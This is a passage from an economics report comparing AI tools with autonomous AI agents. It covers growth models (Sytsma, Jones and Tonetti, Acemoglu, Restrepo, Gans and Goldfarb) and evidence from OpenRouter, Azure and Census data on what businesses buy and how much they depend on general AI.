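Output in Tool World is

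Y = K^α · (A·H)^(1 − α),

where K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, H is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology. The constant α, set at 0.35, determines how much capital contributes. Agent World adds N AI workers, each worth ω people:

Y = K^α · (A·(H + ωN))^(1 − α).

The number of AI workers depends on the stock of computing hardware, C:

N = χ·C.

Each year the economy spends part of its output on new hardware, which gets 15% cheaper annually. After a "takeoff" date, χ also rises as hardware prices fall, to represent agents that help to create more agents:

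χ = χ₀ · (hardware price in 2025 / hardware price now)^η.

By 2045 hardware would be about 26 times cheaper. Each unit of hardware would then support 26 times as many AI workers if η were 1, but only 1.4 times as many if η were 0.1.

Technology improves through research. If R is the total research effort, Sytsma's equation is

yearly increase in A = λ·R·A^φ,

where λ sets the starting rate of progress and φ is about 0.45. Because φ is below 1, research has to keep growing to sustain the same percentage growth in A. When A doubles, for example, the economy needs about 46% more research. Sytsma's text treats a higher φ as making new ideas harder to find, which is the opposite of what the printed equation implies, but both versions make research harder as knowledge grows.

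Tools in Tool World make each human researcher more productive by a fixed percentage. In Agent World, AI researchers work alongside the human ones and add their own ideas. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, choosing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges:

| Uncertain quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Increase in a human researcher's output from AI tools | 10–90% |
| Share of national output spent on new computing hardware | 0.3–10% |
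| People that one AI worker can replace in production (ω) | 1–10 |
| People that one AI researcher can replace | 1–20 |
| AI workers per unit of hardware (χ) | 0.00001–0.01 |
| Earliest year of takeoff | 2026–2030 |
| Response of χ to cheaper hardware (η) | 0.1–1 |

Sytsma considers the evidence for the first two ranges limited and calls the other five highly or purely speculative. The results were:

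| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 times |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 times |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045 its output was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, although the report elsewhere puts the ratio at "three times" and "nearly four times".

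A few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's after twenty years, which is still a huge difference but less than half the headline figure.

In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster than Agent World, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. These runs had inefficient agents and little hardware. The reason is probably that the equations give human researchers in Agent World no boost from tools, so an economy with very few agents can do less research.

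The growth gap depended most on how many AI workers a unit of computing could support, and Sytsma's range for this may be too pessimistic. One unit is the work a processor does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sytsma cites an estimate that the human brain works at about that speed, which would mean that an AI worker needs about a quarter of a unit for an ordinary working day. Yet the most efficient agents in the model need 100 units.

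Growth accelerated sharply only in runs where AI made up at least 90% of the research workforce. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may bring only a fraction of the benefit. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If the number of human researchers stays the same, an AI share of 50% means the research workforce has doubled, and a share of 90% means it has grown tenfold. A country that reached 90% by cutting its number of human researchers would not get the same result.

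### What would justify doing without agents?

Sytsma also calculated how much Tool World's other benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth to make up for its lower output. Through 2045, the amount was 1.2 to 2.8 times national output in 2025, using a discount rate of 8% a year. The lower figure is for a very cautious decision-maker, who gives less weight to the runs with very high growth and so needs less compensation for giving them up. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times.

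Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest, given how much damage a catastrophe could do. If an AI disaster would destroy the equivalent of 100 years of output, for example, avoiding a 1.2–2.8% chance of it would be worth as much as the forgone growth, ignoring risk aversion.

In the same model, bringing the takeoff forward by one year was worth about 60% of annual output in the median run, or roughly 5% for each month.

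### How much follows from the definitions

Sytsma calls Agent World's advantage unsurprising, because the size of the human population limits Tool World by definition and Agent World removes that limit. Other restrictions help keep Tool World's gain down to 3%. AI tools in the model help only researchers, so output does not rise when a nurse or programmer works twice as fast with AI. Each run also keeps the tools' boost to researchers constant for twenty years.

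To close the average gap, tools would have to make the typical worker about 3.6 times as productive by 2045, if capital grew at the same pace. That is a large increase, but human control does not rule it out. A tool that cuts the human time needed for every task by 72% frees as much labour as an agent that fully takes over 72% of the tasks. The loss from keeping people involved therefore depends on how much of their time is needed, which Sytsma's model does not include.

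The two worlds also differ in both breadth and autonomy, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The equations don't measure breadth, so N could stand for copies of one general agent or for thousands of kinds of specialised agent that together can do every job. The growth gap is therefore an estimate of the value of AI that can replace people, whether that AI is general or specialised.

Agent World is also unrealistically favourable to agents. Sytsma assumes they are safe, can do everything a person can, and cause no lasting unemployment or unrest. The equations have no separate limit on energy. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the benefits under these conditions, to be weighed against risks the model leaves out.

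### When machines take over gradually

Jones and Tonetti study an economy in which machines take over one task after another. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They also estimate that if machines had kept improving but taken on no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of growth that extra workers and capital cannot explain) would have disappeared.

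Most of the benefit of automation therefore came from using machines for more kinds of work. This suggests that coverage matters, but not that it requires general AI. Combine harvesters and welding robots each did a narrow range of work, but together with many other machines they raised coverage to 81%. The exact figures are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

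The same framework gives small gains from automating a single part of the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. Making all the work software does free and unlimited would raise output by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1% if it were 0.3. If AI made all mental work free and unlimited, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by just under 20% at σ = 0.3.

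That last result assumes office workers would not take other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%. That would still be far below the gain in Agent World, because the economy would have no more buildings or machines than before, and people would still have to do the physical work that machines could not.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation helping to produce ideas that lead to more automation. In one simulation, machines improve relative to people at the same rate as they have across American business. Annual growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than with constant growth. In the other, every industry improves as fast as the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless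 some essential tasks always need people.

Each simulation has a version in which machines can never do the last 3% of tasks. In the slow simulation, this limit makes no visible difference to income for about 75 years, because the economy still has many other tasks to automate. In the fast one, growth explodes without the limit, but with it growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work.

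Small changes in the assumptions can greatly alter the long-run result. Jones and Tonetti use a number, Φ, to measure how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is below 1 and the population grows by n a year, income per person eventually grows by

Φ·n / (1 − Φ).

In the slow simulation, Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1% a year, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. If Φ were 0.90, eventual growth would be 9% a year. In the fast simulation, Φ is about 2, so growth has no upper limit.

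In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement about AI and growth to economists taking these bottlenecks more seriously than AI researchers do. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of what appears to be a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The blogger thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can become unlimited despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances quickly enough.

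### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI over a ten-year period. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. MIT Sloan reports that he expected AI to be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably in that time. Together, these figures imply an average saving of roughly 13% on each of those tasks. National output would rise by more, 1.1–1.6% according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

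The formula works well when the affected share is small. If AI made 5% of tasks free, the fixed-proportions calculation would give a gain of 5.3%, almost the same as the 5% from Hulten's theorem. If AI made 90% of tasks free, the fixed-proportions calculation would give 900% and Hulten's theorem 90%. We therefore can't use Acemoglu's method to estimate the effects of AI that can do nearly everything, and he did not design it for that.

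Acemoglu's estimate also depends on early studies of which tasks AI could do and how much time it saved. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so 5% now looks like a low estimate of what they can do, though companies may still be slow to use them. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Acemoglu leaves out gains from better science because they may take more than ten years to arrive. Those are the gains that make growth accelerate in Sytsma's model.

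Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) still projects modest effects over a longer period, with AI raising national output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. In its projection, most of the extra growth ends once businesses have widely adopted AI.

Sytsma notes that Tool World's extra growth of 0.2 percentage points a year is close to Acemoglu's estimate. The two figures are low for different reasons, so they do not confirm each other. Acemoglu expects AI to affect few tasks, while Sytsma assumes that tools help only researchers.

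### Work that can stay human

The economy might keep growing quickly even if AI doesn't do every task. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at the same level while everything else expands. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks. People would miss hospitality and the arts, but these may be supplementary because the economy could grow without more of them.

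In Restrepo's model, each kind of work requires some amount of computation, and AI becomes able to do different kinds at different dates. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, the economy no longer needs people and computers in combination. If Q is the total computing power available, and supplementary work is left out for simplicity, output becomes

Y = A·(Q + computing power needed to replace human workers).

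Here A is the output from each unit of computing power. As Q grows, the contribution of human workers becomes a tiny part of the total, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does all scientific work, growth is faster still:

output growth = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β),

where a higher β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. If computing power grew by 20% a year and β were 2, output would grow by 30% a year. That is extraordinary by historical standards, but it does not become infinite.

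An economy that left even one kind of bottleneck work to people would eventually lose this growth, but it would lose little by leaving supplementary work to them. AI therefore doesn't need to cover all 100 tasks in the simple example, though nobody can be sure in advance which ones are safe to leave out. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, offers the categories as illustrations rather than measurements.

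Restrepo's definition of AGI requires computers to do all valuable work without human guidance, but it doesn't require a single system to do it all. Specialised systems could even produce more. For example, if all work were needed in fixed proportions and specialised systems used half as much computing power as a general one, the same data centres would support twice the output.

### The last task in a job

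In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and his fellow economist Avi Goldfarb apply the idea of essential tasks to a single worker, who has a fixed amount of time to divide among several tasks. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the quality of each task depends on the time spent on it, and that the value of the work is all the qualities multiplied together. One badly done task can therefore spoil the whole job, just as a faulty rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

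Suppose a machine takes over k of n tasks, and let θ be the quality of its work compared with the worker's original quality. The worker can now spend more time on the other tasks, and the value of the job changes by a factor of

θ^k · (n / (n − k))^(n − k).

If a job has ten tasks, a machine that does five of them as well as the worker did multiplies the value of the job by 32. Even a machine that did those five only slightly more than half as well would raise the job's value. These figures are exaggerated, because a lawyer who spends twice as long on a case rarely gives advice twice as good, but some increase in value is plausible.

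Automating the last task is harder to justify on quality alone. When the machine does nine of the ten tasks, the worker can spend the whole day on the tenth and do it ten times as well as before. To match that, the machine would have to be ten times as good at the tenth task as the worker originally was.

A company can profit from automating the last task in a job, even if the quality of the work falls, because it saves the worker's wages. Imas gives the example of a $10 million investment that automates one task. If 19 other tasks remain, the company still has to employ someone, but if that was the last task, the whole job disappears.

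Gans and Goldfarb also show that automating one task changes the value of automating others, so companies may adopt AI for several tasks at once. That could favour a broad system that can do all of those tasks, but a seller could also offer a set of specialised systems.

### Would a complete set of specialised systems do as well?

None of these economists directly compares general AI with specialised AI, and their models need much more autonomy than breadth:

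| | Breadth each AI system needs | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sytsma | Described as general in Agent World, but absent from the equations | Complete in Agent World, none in Tool World |
| Restrepo | None, if all the systems together can do the bottleneck work | Complete |
| Jones and Tonetti | None | Complete within each automated task |
| Gans and Goldfarb | None | Complete within each automated task |
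| Acemoglu | None | Not necessary if AI saves people time |

By these equations, a set of specialised systems would produce the same gain as general AI if it did all the same work at the same cost and with as little human help. The practical difficulty is building systems that cover all of that work.

Rare tasks are the most likely to remain unautomated without general AI, because few of them would repay the cost of developing a specialised system. Each may be tiny, but if together they made up 5% of all work and tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, specialised systems that did everything else could raise output to at most 20 times its original level. A general system that also did four-fifths of the rare work would raise that limit to 100 times.

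A lack of training data could leave similar gaps. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data from one task can help AI learn others. If all tasks are connected strongly enough, AI eventually automates them all, even when they are strong complements. If the connections to some tasks are weak, AI may quickly take over one group of tasks while people continue to do most of the work in the rest. Specialised systems would lose much of the benefit of sharing data across tasks unless their developers built them from a general model.

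Even a complete set of specialised systems would lose part of the gain if people had to pass work between them. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the benefit of AI depends on the order of the tasks as well as how many of them AI can do. For example, if AI does five steps of a ten-step job and people do the other five, the work changes hands once if AI's steps all come first, but nine times if the steps alternate. Specialised systems could avoid most of this loss by passing work directly to one another. They would need autonomy to do so, but no single system would need to handle a wide range of tasks.

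An economy could do most of its daily work with specialised agents and still depend on general models to create them. Once it had specialised agents for all its existing work, it would lose little output by retiring the general models, until new kinds of work required new agents.

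## What do businesses buy, and could they do without it?

Growth models compare economies that don't exist yet, but firms are already choosing which AI products to buy. Their purchases are good evidence of which abilities are worth the money. They are weaker evidence of what firms need, because a firm may buy something useful that it could give up without much harm.

### Data from two marketplaces

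Some of the most detailed sales data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection and charges by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analyses OpenRouter's prices starting in July 2023 and its usage figures starting in January 2025. It also uses records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, of how much each business customer used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. OpenRouter offers nearly every model on sale but mostly publishes totals. Azure's records track individual firms, but its customers mainly used OpenAI's models in that period. A 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* relies on the OpenRouter data and has the same main findings on prices.

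To compare models, the researchers used an index from Artificial Analysis that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. On a scale of 0 to 100, the original GPT-4 scored 24, and the best model on sale in December 2025 scored over 70.

### More ability for the same money

The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers mostly used the falling prices to get better models rather than smaller bills. The median token came from a model that scored 30 at the start of the year and 44 at the end.

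Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score, but closed models still processed most of the tokens. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the open-weight share stayed below 30% throughout, but their more detailed account has it rising from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December.

There are two likely reasons customers buy the expensive models. The tests may miss qualities that customers value, in which case the cheap models aren't true substitutes. Or customers may worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand, in which case many could switch and save money if they had to. We can't distinguish between these reasons using the sales data.

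The capability of the models customers used depended heavily on the task. Programmers used the most capable models on average, with a score of 51, followed by people with scientific questions, at 47. Customers used much weaker models for translation, where the average was 32, and for role-play, in which the user chats with an invented character. Even the programmers' average was well below the best score available, though Demirer and colleagues describe their demand as close to the frontier.

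Prices varied even more. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for help ranking web pages higher in search results, but only 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work. The legal figure is surprising, since legal mistakes can be expensive. Perhaps much of the work was sorting documents in bulk, which takes less ability than giving legal advice.

Individual models did not stay popular for long. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of tokens, and none had existed in February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models barely changed. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have attracted new use instead of replacing other models. Customers could evidently do without any particular model, as long as they had a similar or better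 one to move to.

On Azure, just over half of firms used a single model in any given month. Most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one model, which suggests that they were only trying out the rest. This is some evidence that firms were not assembling collections of specialised models, although Azure's limited range would have made such collections hard to find there.

### How sensitive are buyers to price?

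Economists measure price sensitivity by elasticity, the percentage change in use associated with a 1% rise in price. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at −1.11. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also used OpenRouter's data but found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06.

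The two studies compare different things. Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's total use against its price and fitted a line, which was almost flat. But expensive models tend to be better, and their quality attracts customers whom the price would otherwise put off. Suppose a weak model costs 20 cents per million tokens, a strong one costs $2, and each sells a billion tokens a day. A line through those two points is flat, even if the strong model would sell twice as much at half the price.

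Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Their equation is roughly

log(use) = β·log(price) + effects of speed, delay and maximum text length + M + H,

where β is the elasticity. M is a separate constant for each model on each day, which absorbs anything that makes the model popular that day. H is a constant for each host of each model, which absorbs lasting differences between hosts. When the researchers left out these constants and adjusted only for the date, their estimate fell to −0.55. Ignoring differences in quality therefore hid about half of the response to price.

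At a price elasticity of −1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue. Some of the increase in sales comes from OpenRouter's software, which uses price as one factor in choosing a host when the customer lets it choose.

Neither estimate measures how much less AI businesses would use if every model became more expensive. Customers can easily switch between hosts of the same model, so the response to a general price rise should be smaller than the response to a rise at one host, at least at first. Over several years it could be much larger, because businesses would have time to redesign their products.

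If businesses barely cut their use of AI when its price rose, that would not prove they need it either. A company that spends $50 a month on AI may ignore a doubling of the price because the bill is too small to bother with.

### Prices and market shares in 2026

Prices have fallen most steeply for models below the top of the range. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted 60 prices from 2020 to early 2026 into three tiers and fitted a steady rate of decline to each.

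| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Estimated time for the price to halve | Share of price variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.1 years | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50–5 | 1.5 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.6 years | 3% |

Prices in the flagship tier show almost no trend, partly because developers charged much more for new models that reason at length before answering. The exact rates of change are unreliable because there are few observations and Du used price to help decide which tier a model belonged to. But the general pattern fits the OpenRouter data. Developers keep charging high prices for their newest models, but a customer who waits a year or two can get the same ability for far less.

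Du also estimates that the market has become less concentrated. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares and is 10,000 for a monopoly. It fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which is roughly like going from two equal firms to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. These figures are rough because Du had no sales data and inferred the shares from indirect evidence.

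Competition can look weaker within a single task. On OpenRouter in 2025, the concentration index was nearly 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming. Use of open-weight models is concentrated too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 16 model families received 87% of requests made through the Chinese service AI Ping. Older versions kept some of their users after newer ones came out, perhaps because developers who had already tested a product with one version saw little reason to repeat the work.

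A much cheaper model can be worth using even if it is clearly weaker. Suppose a cheap model completes 65% of a firm's coding tasks and a frontier model completes 85%, but the cheap one costs a tenth as much. By the earlier formula for the cost of mistakes, the frontier model is the better choice if a failure costs more than 4.5 times the frontier model's price per task. If that price is $2, the threshold is $9, the cost of a few minutes of a programmer's time.

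A firm that can test the results automatically could instead use a cascade, trying the cheap model first and sending only its failures to the frontier model. If the tests were free and perfectly accurate, and each model cost the same on hard tasks as on easy ones, this would cost 45% as much as using the frontier model for everything and succeed at least as often. The firm would need the frontier model for only about a third of its tasks.

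### Which buyers are missing

OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at young companies, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent use. The Azure data adds larger and older firms but ends in mid-2025. Both datasets cover only model access that customers buy by the token, so they leave out employees' ChatGPT subscriptions, open-weight models that firms run on their own computers, and AI features inside other software.

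They also leave out most specialised AI. A hospital's scan reader or a bank's fraud detector would not appear in either dataset unless it used one of these language models. The sales figures are therefore good evidence of which general models customers prefer, but weak evidence of how often they choose a general model over a specialised system.

### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any of their business functions. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share that had at 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest surveys and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. In May, the share was 39.7% in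 the information industry and about 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

About three-quarters of American businesses were operating without AI, as far as survey respondents knew. This is strong evidence that most firms do not yet need it to survive, though some may be slowly falling behind competitors.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compared several American measures of AI adoption, which TechInformed reports ranged from about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 to 78% of the labour force working at firms that had adopted AI.

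Much of that gap comes from what each survey counts. A large company counts as one firm in the Census figure but as thousands of workers in a measure based on the labour force. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), weighting by employment raised the Census figure from 18% to 32%. The rest may come from how much a firm must use AI to count as a user, and from who answers the survey. An owner may not know that an employee uses a chatbot, and an executive may overstate the company's use to make it look modern.

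The survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which gave lower figures. Ramp, which handles company spending, objected in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that this missed uses such as finance and customer service. Its payment records showed that 46.6% of its own customers were using AI, but those customers may be unusually keen on new software. Because of a presidential order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since 19 October 2026. Willison notes that this might change the answers.

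The Census question also covers general and specialised AI. Until October, its examples included machine learning and voice recognition, so a firm that used only a narrow forecasting program could truthfully answer yes. The share of firms that use general models could therefore be lower than the headline figure.

### What firms spend and what they gain

Most firms spend little on AI. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of American executives about all their firms' AI costs, including software, hardware, training and IT support. Average spending was $1,358 per employee in 2025, and the executives expected it to reach $2,068 in 2026. But more than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, less than a year's subscription to a $20-a-month chatbot. A tenth of firms planned to spend at least $2,800.

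Whether a firm could manage without a product depends on how much it would lose, not on how much it pays. Many offices pay little for internet access but would struggle to work without it. So far, most executives report only small gains from AI.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. About 58% of the firms had invested in AI in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026. The researchers asked executives how much AI had changed output per worker. As a second measure of productivity, they asked how much AI had changed sales and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in sales.

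| Average gain in productivity from AI | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly by executives | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by changes in sales and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap arises mainly because better work takes time to bring in more sales. They point out that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the gain implied by the executives' expectations for 2026. But both numbers depend on the same executives' judgement, and those executives may be too optimistic. The averages also don't show that at least half of the firms reported no gain in 2025.

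By a rough calculation, the costs and benefits of AI may have been close. If a firm had sales of $200,000 per employee, a 0.6% gain would add $1,200 in sales per employee. That is slightly less than average AI spending per employee in 2025, though much more than most firms spend. Profit would rise by less than $1,200 because the extra sales would bring costs of their own.

Yotzov and colleagues found even less effect. Nine in ten executives said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

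In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, 42% of the firms that did not invest in AI in 2025 considered the technology too immature, 36% said their staff were not trained to use it, and 36% worried about privacy. Only 21% said AI did not apply to their industry. Most of these firms seem to have been waiting rather than rejecting AI for good, and they could wait only because it did them little harm.

The effect on the whole economy is harder to measure. American productivity rose faster in 2024 and 2025, and some economists partly credit AI, but Baslandze and colleagues consider its role unclear. Someone who thinks the economy already depends on AI would have to show that the surveys miss most of the benefit.

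### Do firms without AI lose customers?

The best evidence that firms need general AI to compete would be customers switching from firms without it to firms with it. The available studies provide less direct evidence, and many are about an earlier kind of AI.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues measured firms' investment in AI by how many employees they had with AI skills. Northwest Education's *Investing in AI Boosts Firm Growth* reports that firms that invested more increased their sales and employment, and that their industries became more concentrated. The study period predates generative AI, so most of the systems must have been fairly specialised. If those systems gave firms an advantage, that is evidence that AI is valuable, but not that firms need a general model.

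An industry can become more concentrated without any firm losing customers. If one of ten equal-sized firms adopts AI and grows by 20%, concentration rises whether the firm finds new customers or takes them from its rivals. The other nine firms lose no sales in the first case, and each loses about 2% of its sales in the second.

The Smith School of Business' *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* describes newer work on large American companies, which again uses employees' skills to measure investment in AI. Between 2018 and 2024, productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster at firms that increased their AI investment by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between firms. The gains built up over several years as firms used AI to improve their processes and data. To catch up, a rival that waited would have needed to make similar improvements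 as well as buy a subscription.

That effect is larger than most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported, but it applies to companies that hired AI specialists. A shop that only pays for a chatbot would count as having no AI investment by this measure. Babina (2026), in a review with the same title, warns that differences like these can lead researchers to different conclusions about what AI does for firms.

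Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more of their work performed better, while Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was higher among younger and more productive firms. Successful firms may adopt AI because they have money and skilled staff to spare. A better test would compare similar firms that got access to AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their success. It would also track both their sales and their rivals' sales.

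### When access disappears

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the work of programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Many people in Italy apparently got around the block.

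Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample and reached a different result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Together, the two papers suggest that programmers could manage without ChatGPT in 2023, though changing their habits caused some disruption.

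The same block would probably do more harm today, because many firms have built AI into their products and now give agents whole jobs. A firm can protect itself by arranging a second supplier. OpenRouter, for example, lets developers name a backup model in case their first choice fails. A company with a good backup may depend heavily on general AI without depending on any one developer. But most firms on Azure gave nearly all their work to one model, which suggests that many would need time to switch.

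### Siri and Gemini

Apple, for example, turned to another company's general model for its voice assistant, Siri. It announced a more capable Siri in 2024 but postponed it the following year. In June 2026 it presented a new version, Siri AI, as part of the iPhone software iOS 27. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, calls it a huge upgrade that took longer than expected. *Apple bets on AI again* (Gulf News, 2026) reports that Apple used Google's Gemini for the new features. Apple's software chief explained the collaboration to reporters, according to *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (Miller, 2026). *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the new Siri uses five models built from Gemini and is not available in the European Union.

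A general model was not essential to the iPhone, which kept selling in enormous numbers with the old Siri, an assistant that was good at setting timers but poor at open-ended requests. The new Siri probably does need one, because users can ask it about almost anything and no practical set of narrow systems would cover every request.

However, Apple built on Google's model instead of training the original itself, even though it is one of the richest companies in the world and had good reason to want its own. This fits the earlier argument about sharing the cost of training. The five models also show that a product can rely on a single general family without sending every request to the same large model.

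The European exclusion may later provide better evidence. If iPhone sales hold up as well in Europe as elsewhere, few customers can consider Siri AI essential to the phone. If sales fall behind, the missing assistant might be one reason, though exchange rates and local competition could also explain the gap.

### Some general model or the best one?

A firm can need a general model without needing the best one. OpenRouter's translation customers used models with an average score of 32, less than half the best score available. That is still higher than the 24 scored by the original GPT-4, the best model in the world in 2023. The models these customers used were fairly weak by the standards of 2025 only because those standards had risen so quickly.

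We can think of each task as requiring a minimum level of ability. A product below that level is too unreliable to sell, and improvements beyond it add little. A firm needs the best model only while no cheaper one reaches the minimum. Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on the index was associated with a price about 4% higher. At that rate, a model scoring 70 would cost nearly three times as much as one with the median score of 44, and the extra money would be wasted on a task that needs only 40.

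Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the customers who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the same model five months later. Customers who started later left sooner. The researchers suggest that the early customers had a problem no previous model could solve, built their product around the first one that could, and then had little reason to switch. Even so, most of the early customers had stopped using those models within five months.

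For some products, no fixed level of model quality is enough, because customers compare them directly with rivals. A company that sells a coding assistant may lose programmers as soon as another assistant fixes more bugs, and programmers using OpenRouter moved quickly to each new version of Claude. Such a company may always need one of the best models, or a specialised model close to that level, like the one Cursor built. A supermarket that uses AI to answer questions about opening hours can keep the same model for years.

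Tasks that need only a fixed level of capability become cheaper as models improve, and the firms doing them stop needing frontier models. The average price on OpenRouter stayed level in 2025 because other work replaced these tasks on the expensive models, including programming jobs that earlier models could not do.

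## Does market pressure speed up the development of general systems?

Programmers who switch to each new model give developers a reason to keep releasing better ones, and their payments help cover the cost. This can create a loop in which money from sales, and from investors who expect future sales, pays for the computing power to train and run stronger models, which bring in more sales.

Such a loop can speed up development without making it accelerate for ever. Let r be the further spending on AI that one extra dollar of spending eventually makes possible, through new sales and new investment. If r is below 1, the first dollar leads to total spending of

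1 / (1 − r).

At r = 0.6, for example, an initial $1 leads to $2.50 of spending in all. If r were 1 or more, spending would keep growing until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it. The value of r is hard to measure, but developers' accounts give some evidence about each link.

### From sales to computing power

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Sacra, an investment research site, gives the quarterly revenue:

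| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

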